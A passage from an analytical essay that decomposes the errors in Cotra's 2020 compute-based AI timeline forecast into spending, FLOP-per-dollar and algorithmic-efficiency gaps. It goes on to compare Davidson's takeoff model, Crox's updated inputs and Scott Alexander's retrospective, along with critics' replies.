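Her forecast projected that training compute would grow about 460-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, while the estimated growth was 1,700-fold. The forecast started too high but grew too slowly, and the estimates caught up with it in 2025. If compute had kept growing at the measured pace, her forecast would have been too low from then on.

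### The long-run rates against the measured ones

Cotra assumed that, in the long run, spending on the largest training run and FLOP per dollar would each grow 1.32× a year, so training compute would grow 1.74× a year. Epoch AI estimates that since 2020, training costs have grown 3.5× a year and training compute 5× a year. FLOP per dollar has grown about 1.4× a year.

The gap for each factor is the logarithm of the measured rate minus the logarithm of Cotra's rate.

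| Factor | Cotra's long-run rate | Measured rate | Gap in orders of magnitude a year | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.32 | 3.5 | 0.42 | 94% |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.32 | 1.4 | 0.03 | 6% |
| Training compute | 1.74 | 4.9 | 0.45 | 100% |

Over five years, computation would grow 16-fold at Cotra's long-run rates and about 2,800-fold at the measured rates, which is nearly 180 times as much. Spending accounts for almost all of the difference.

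The close match between 4.9 and Epoch's 5× proves little, because Epoch seems to have derived its 3.5× for spending from its figure for compute. But spending accounts for 91% of the gap even at 2.4× a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found by costing each model separately. With 3.5× for spending and a chip rate of 1.49×, Epoch's faster figure for chips sold since 2023, the share is 89%.

### The path she gave for 2020 to 2025

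This comparison is fair for FLOP per dollar, since Cotra applied the same rate from 2020 onwards, but not for spending, because she meant the slow rate only for the years after 2025. Applying the slow rate from 2020 would wrongly attribute to her a forecast of about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the largest training run of 2025.

The rate of spending growth she expected before 2025 depends on which of her figures is the starting point and whether the billion dollars applies to the start or end of 2025.

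| Spending forecast | Yearly factor for spending | Yearly factor for compute | Compute growth against the measured 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate after 2025 | 1.32 | 1.7 | 2.8 times too low |
| $20 million at the end of 2020, $1 billion at the end of 2025 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.7 times too low |
| $20 million at the end of 2020, $1 billion at the start of 2025 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 1.4 times too low |
| $1 million in 2020, $1 billion five years later | 4.0 | 5.3 | 1.1 times too high |

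Assuming that spending grows 2.2× a year, instead of at the post-2025 rate, halves the gap in compute growth, though spending still accounts for 89% of it. After five years, the forecast for compute is too low by a factor of 14 instead of nearly 180. With AlphaStar as the starting point, she slightly overestimated growth.

The measured rate also depends on how it is calculated. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the cost of the record run grew by about 2.9× a year. Cotra's spending rate of 2.7× is nearly right by that measure, and her rate for FLOP per dollar was off by about as much. So the claim that she badly underestimated spending growth is true only of a rate she meant for later years.

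There is little data from after 2025 yet to test that later rate. The rough estimates for GPT-6 Astra are compatible with 1.32× a year. The two rates will be easy to tell apart by the end of 2027. If costs grow from Grok 4's $490 million, a run would then cost just under $1 billion at 1.32× a year and about $11 billion at 3.5× a year.

### The share due to algorithms

The model's rate for algorithmic efficiency was also too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that algorithmic efficiency includes gains from better training data. Cotra's halving times imply a gain of about 1.3× a year, while Epoch AI uses 3×. Her main source was a study of image classifiers in which the compute requirement halved every 16 months, a gain of 1.7× a year. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can't optimise directly for a transformative system as they can for a narrow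 test, but even the study's rate would have been far too low. The gap between 1.3× and 3× is 0.36 orders of magnitude a year. That is about 45% of the total error in the growth of effective compute if spending is scored on her post-2025 rate, and about 60% if it is scored on growth of 2.2× a year.

### From growth rates to years

The same errors can also be expressed in years. Cotra gave most weight to the medium-horizon hypothesis, in which a network gets feedback after hours or days. Its median requirement was about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with the methods of 2020. If the largest run in mid-2025 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the time remaining is

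years = log(requirement ÷ effective compute in 2025) ÷ log(combined yearly factor)

For this hypothesis, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two years, a gain of 1.41× a year. Between the start of 2020 and mid-2025, that gain multiplies effective compute by 6.7, to 3.4 × 10²⁷, which is still too low by a factor of about 9 million. At her combined growth rate of 2.46× a year (1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41), closing the gap would take about 18 years.

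Her model also caps spending on one run at 1% of the largest economy's output and, for this hypothesis, limits the reduction in the requirement from better algorithms to a factor of 1,000. The table replaces her rates with the measured ones, first one at a time and then together.

| Rates replaced | Year affordable, no ceilings | Year affordable, with her ceilings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2043 | 2045 |
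| FLOP per dollar (1.4×) | 2042 | 2043 |
| Spending (3.5×) | 2034 | 2040 |
| Algorithmic efficiency (3×) | 2033 | 2045 |
| All three | 2030 | 2038 |

This is much cruder than Cotra's model, which covers six hypotheses and bends each curve gradually towards its ceiling. But it shows why people who agree on the growth rates can disagree about which one mattered. Without ceilings, correcting either spending or algorithms brings the date forward by about ten years, while correcting FLOP per dollar brings it forward by about one year.

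The spending entry in the middle column is impossible, though, because it implies that a run in 2034 would cost over $20 trillion, about two-thirds of US output. With the ceiling in place, faster spending saves five years instead of nine.

Because of the ceiling on algorithmic gains, faster progress alone doesn't change when developers can afford enough computation under this hypothesis. Even at Cotra's slow rate, they reach the 1,000-fold ceiling by 2040, five years before they can afford the remaining computation. At 3× a year, the gain since 2020 would have passed 1,000-fold in the spring of 2026. If that rate is right and applies to transformative systems, the ceiling was also too low, and correcting only the rate leaves much of the error in place.

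### Davidson's model

Cotra's model also makes the simplifying assumption that AI has no effect on the pace of progress until a transformative system exists. In January 2023, Open Philanthropy published a successor by Tom Davidson that drops this assumption. Davidson mainly asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020.

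*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives a best guess that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, and interpolates between those two points to estimate the requirement for every level in between. The model then simulates the economy year by year. As training runs grow, AI takes over more tasks, including some of the research on chips and algorithms, and this research makes the next runs larger and more efficient. Counting the work of AI that can do only some tasks makes the predicted date of full automation earlier.

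Davidson's spending assumption has several parts. The share of world output spent on computation grows 19% a year, the share of that computation used for the largest training run grows 55% a year, and world output grows 3% a year. Together:

1.19 × 1.55 × 1.03 = 1.9

Spending on the largest run therefore grows 1.9× a year, faster than Cotra's long-run rate but well below the measured 3.5×. At the default settings, this growth lasts only until around 2029, when the run reaches its limit of 10% of the world's computation. Growth in physical compute then falls to about 25% a year.

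Faster growth resumes at what Davidson calls wake-up, when investors and governments realise how much money advanced AI could make and greatly increase their spending. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* puts his guess for this date at about 2034 and calls it far too conservative, since investors were already excited about AI when the post was written. Davidson described the mechanism that raised spending but expected it about a decade too late.

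### Crox's update

In 2025 John Crox put newer numbers into Davidson's model, making two changes and reporting the effect of each. With its default settings, the model had predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040. Astral Codex Ten quotes a median of 2043, which summarizes the same model in a different way.

| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's defaults | about 2040 |
| Growth rates from Epoch AI | late 2034 |
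| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The first change was to the growth rates. Training compute was growing 4–5× a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3×, so effective compute was growing about 12× a year, compared with about 2.5× under Davidson's defaults. Over five years, that difference compounds to more than 2,500-fold.

Davidson's model calculates algorithmic progress from two settings, the growth in research inputs and the returns to research. Crox left the returns at 1.25, so each doubling of research inputs produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. To get a threefold efficiency gain a year, Crox set research inputs to grow 2.4× a year, since 2.4 to the power 1.25 is about 3.

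The lower requirement is more debatable. Davidson assumed that full automation would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Crox started from the best models of late 2024, which he estimated at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, and judged that they could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Following Davidson's curve up from that point gives a requirement of about 2 × 10³² FLOP, lower by a factor of 5,000. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% is hard to support with data, and used values from 1% to 10% in different scenarios.

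Crox's date of 2030 for full automation depends on both the growth rates and the lower requirement, though Alexander's retrospective presents it as the result of putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model. The growth rates alone bring the date only to late 2034. The 2030 date is also an average over Crox's scenarios, in which full automation arrives in 2026 in the most aggressive case, 2027 or 2028 in the central case and 2035 in the most conservative.

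In Crox's central scenario, growth in training compute slows from 4× a year to 2.5× by 2030, because the data centres would otherwise cost hundreds of billions of dollars each. Crox later accepted that they would still cost more than the scenario allowed. The scenario had assumed that a single run would take about half of a company's computing budget, but GPT-4.5 took about 5% of OpenAI's. The training runs themselves may still be affordable, but Crox conceded that the model can't be used to show that companies could also pay for everything else they need.

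### Alexander's retrospective

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used Crox's work to ask why Cotra's date now looked about twenty years too late. He concluded that she came close on spending and FLOP per dollar, left out run length, and "got killed on algorithmic progress". This is nearly the opposite of the growth comparison above, in which spending accounts for nine-tenths of the error in computation.

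Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as spending. Alexander's figures, from Epoch's data, are growth of 3.6× a year for physical compute, 3.0× for algorithms and 10.7× for the two together. With run length as a separate factor growing 1.4–1.5× a year, and FLOP per dollar growing 1.4×, spending can only have grown by 1.7–1.8×. That is about how fast the number of chips per run grew in Epoch's decomposition, and the numbers from that decomposition reproduce his total:

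| Factor | Cotra's rates | Epoch AI's decomposition, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.3–1.4 | 1.7 (number of chips) |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.4 (speed of chips) |
| Run length | not separate | 1.5 |
| Physical compute | 1.7–1.9 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 2.3–2.4 | 10.7 |

Alexander's verdict follows from this definition, under which Cotra's 1.3–1.4 is fairly close to 1.7. Her own definition of spending already includes run length, so her estimate should be compared with about 2.6× a year, and it no longer looks close. Alexander's decomposition puts part of her spending error in the separate row for run length.

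His post also gives 3.6× both as the growth of physical compute in Epoch's data and, later, as the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected. The second use is probably a mistake, because Cotra's long-run rates give only 2.3–2.4× and Crox put Davidson's at about 2.5×. It could be right for Cotra if spending grew 2.1× a year, which is close to her path for 2020–2025, but Alexander's judgment that she was close on spending is also consistent with the slower rate. If it is a mistake, it makes the forecasts look better than they were. Compared with growth of 10.7× a year, a forecast of 3.6× would be too low by a factor of about 230 after five years, and a forecast of 2.4× by about 1,800.

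Alexander adds that Cotra's smaller errors were all in the same direction. That is true of her growth rates, but her assumed spending levels before 2025 were too high.

The post argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's date very close to current expectations. In the medium-horizon example, this holds only without her ceiling on algorithmic gains. Correcting spending would have brought the date forward by nearly as much as correcting algorithmic progress if there were no ceilings, and by much more with the ceilings in place.

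Alexander also asks why Cotra's own tests didn't reveal the problem. She had varied her inputs and still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many people now expect. In an earlier critique that Alexander quotes, Marius Hobbhahn argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the halving times of compute prices and algorithmic requirements. Using a range for each would have widened the forecast and might have shown which rates mattered most.

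### Was acceleration by AI the missing factor?

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion Eliezer Yudkowsky opened, one participant agrees that Cotra's dates were too late but argues that the main mistake was instead leaving out the speed-up that AI causes before it becomes transformative. Davidson's model added this speed-up, and another participant, who worked on the model's software, recalls that a spreadsheet with the basic argument existed by December 2021.

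Alexander estimates that Davidson's addition moved the forecast ten years earlier, from 2053 to 2043, compared with the five or six years that Crox got from the new growth rates alone. But the addition can't explain why measured growth rates from 2020 to 2025 were so much higher than forecast. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that AI self-improvement had barely begun to have effects. The rise in training compute up to Grok 4 came from larger budgets, longer runs and better chips.

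### Replies about the method

Some critics think Alexander gives the model too much credit even with corrected inputs. Yudkowsky had argued at the time of Cotra's forecast that estimates based on brains and evolution had no real connection to how developers would build AI, and that a new paradigm would make the calculation obsolete. Alexander replied that no such paradigm had arrived, since progress had come mostly from scale, as Cotra expected.

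One reply to the retrospective is based on reasoning models. GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, a much smaller increase than between earlier numbered models. If AI progress sped up anyway, then according to this reply, a forecast that follows training compute missed an important part of what happened.

A commenter defended Cotra on this point. The commenter estimated that reasoning gave developers about two years of progress almost free, but argued that letting a model think for much longer soon costs more than hiring a person. On this view, reasoning was a large one-time gain, and training compute still drives progress over the long run. Both arguments concern how much capability developers get per FLOP, which Cotra's model would have to treat as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, so neither changes the measured growth in dollars or FLOP.

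The same critic objects to how Cotra averaged her anchors. Alexander noted that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result. The critic compares this to an economist whose growth forecast includes the return of Christ at the low end and the arrival of aliens at the high end. The two extremes may cancel out, but a reader should also doubt the middle of the forecast because the same person produced it.

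The critic accepts that rough estimates work when every input is known to within about a factor of two. With five such inputs, the typical error in the product is less than a factor of five. Spending and FLOP per dollar in 2025 were known this well, but the compute required for a transformative system was far less certain, since the medians of Cotra's hypotheses range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

### Growth rates or the requirement?

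The same arithmetic supports Kokotajlo's view that the requirement matters more than the growth rates. At Cotra's combined rate of 2.46× a year, the 13 orders of magnitude between her lowest and highest hypotheses take 33 years to cross. Replacing all three growth rates in the medium-horizon example, without ceilings, moved the date by only 13 years. Crox's results also support this view, since lowering the requirement moved the date by eight years and raising the growth rates moved it by five or six.

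However, an error in the requirement shifts the date by fewer years when growth is faster. If Cotra had set the requirement 10,000 times too high, correcting it would bring the date forward by ten years at her growth rates, but by less than three and a half at the measured ones. At the measured rates, all 13 orders of magnitude would take only 11 years, if developers could sustain that growth for so long.

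Kokotajlo recalls that he went through Cotra's spreadsheet when it came out, changed each input to a value he thought was more accurate, and got a median of about 2030. A critic asked why, if the same model could produce 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that the intuition came first. He replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

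A reader of Alexander's retrospective raised a similar doubt about Cotra, suggesting that if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a date that sounded reasonable. Alexander thought this unlikely because Cotra had only one good study of algorithmic progress to draw on, and most of her other inputs held up. The reader replied that Cotra had shortened her timelines in 2022 with about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so she had other ways to reach an earlier date.

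Cotra has since shortened her timelines further. She now gives roughly a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032, for a milestone less demanding than transformative AI. Her 2020 model gave about 5% and 9–11% for those dates. Part of that fivefold difference comes from the easier milestone. But the comparison also understates her shift, because the 2020 model estimated only when a developer could afford to train the system, and building it would take longer.
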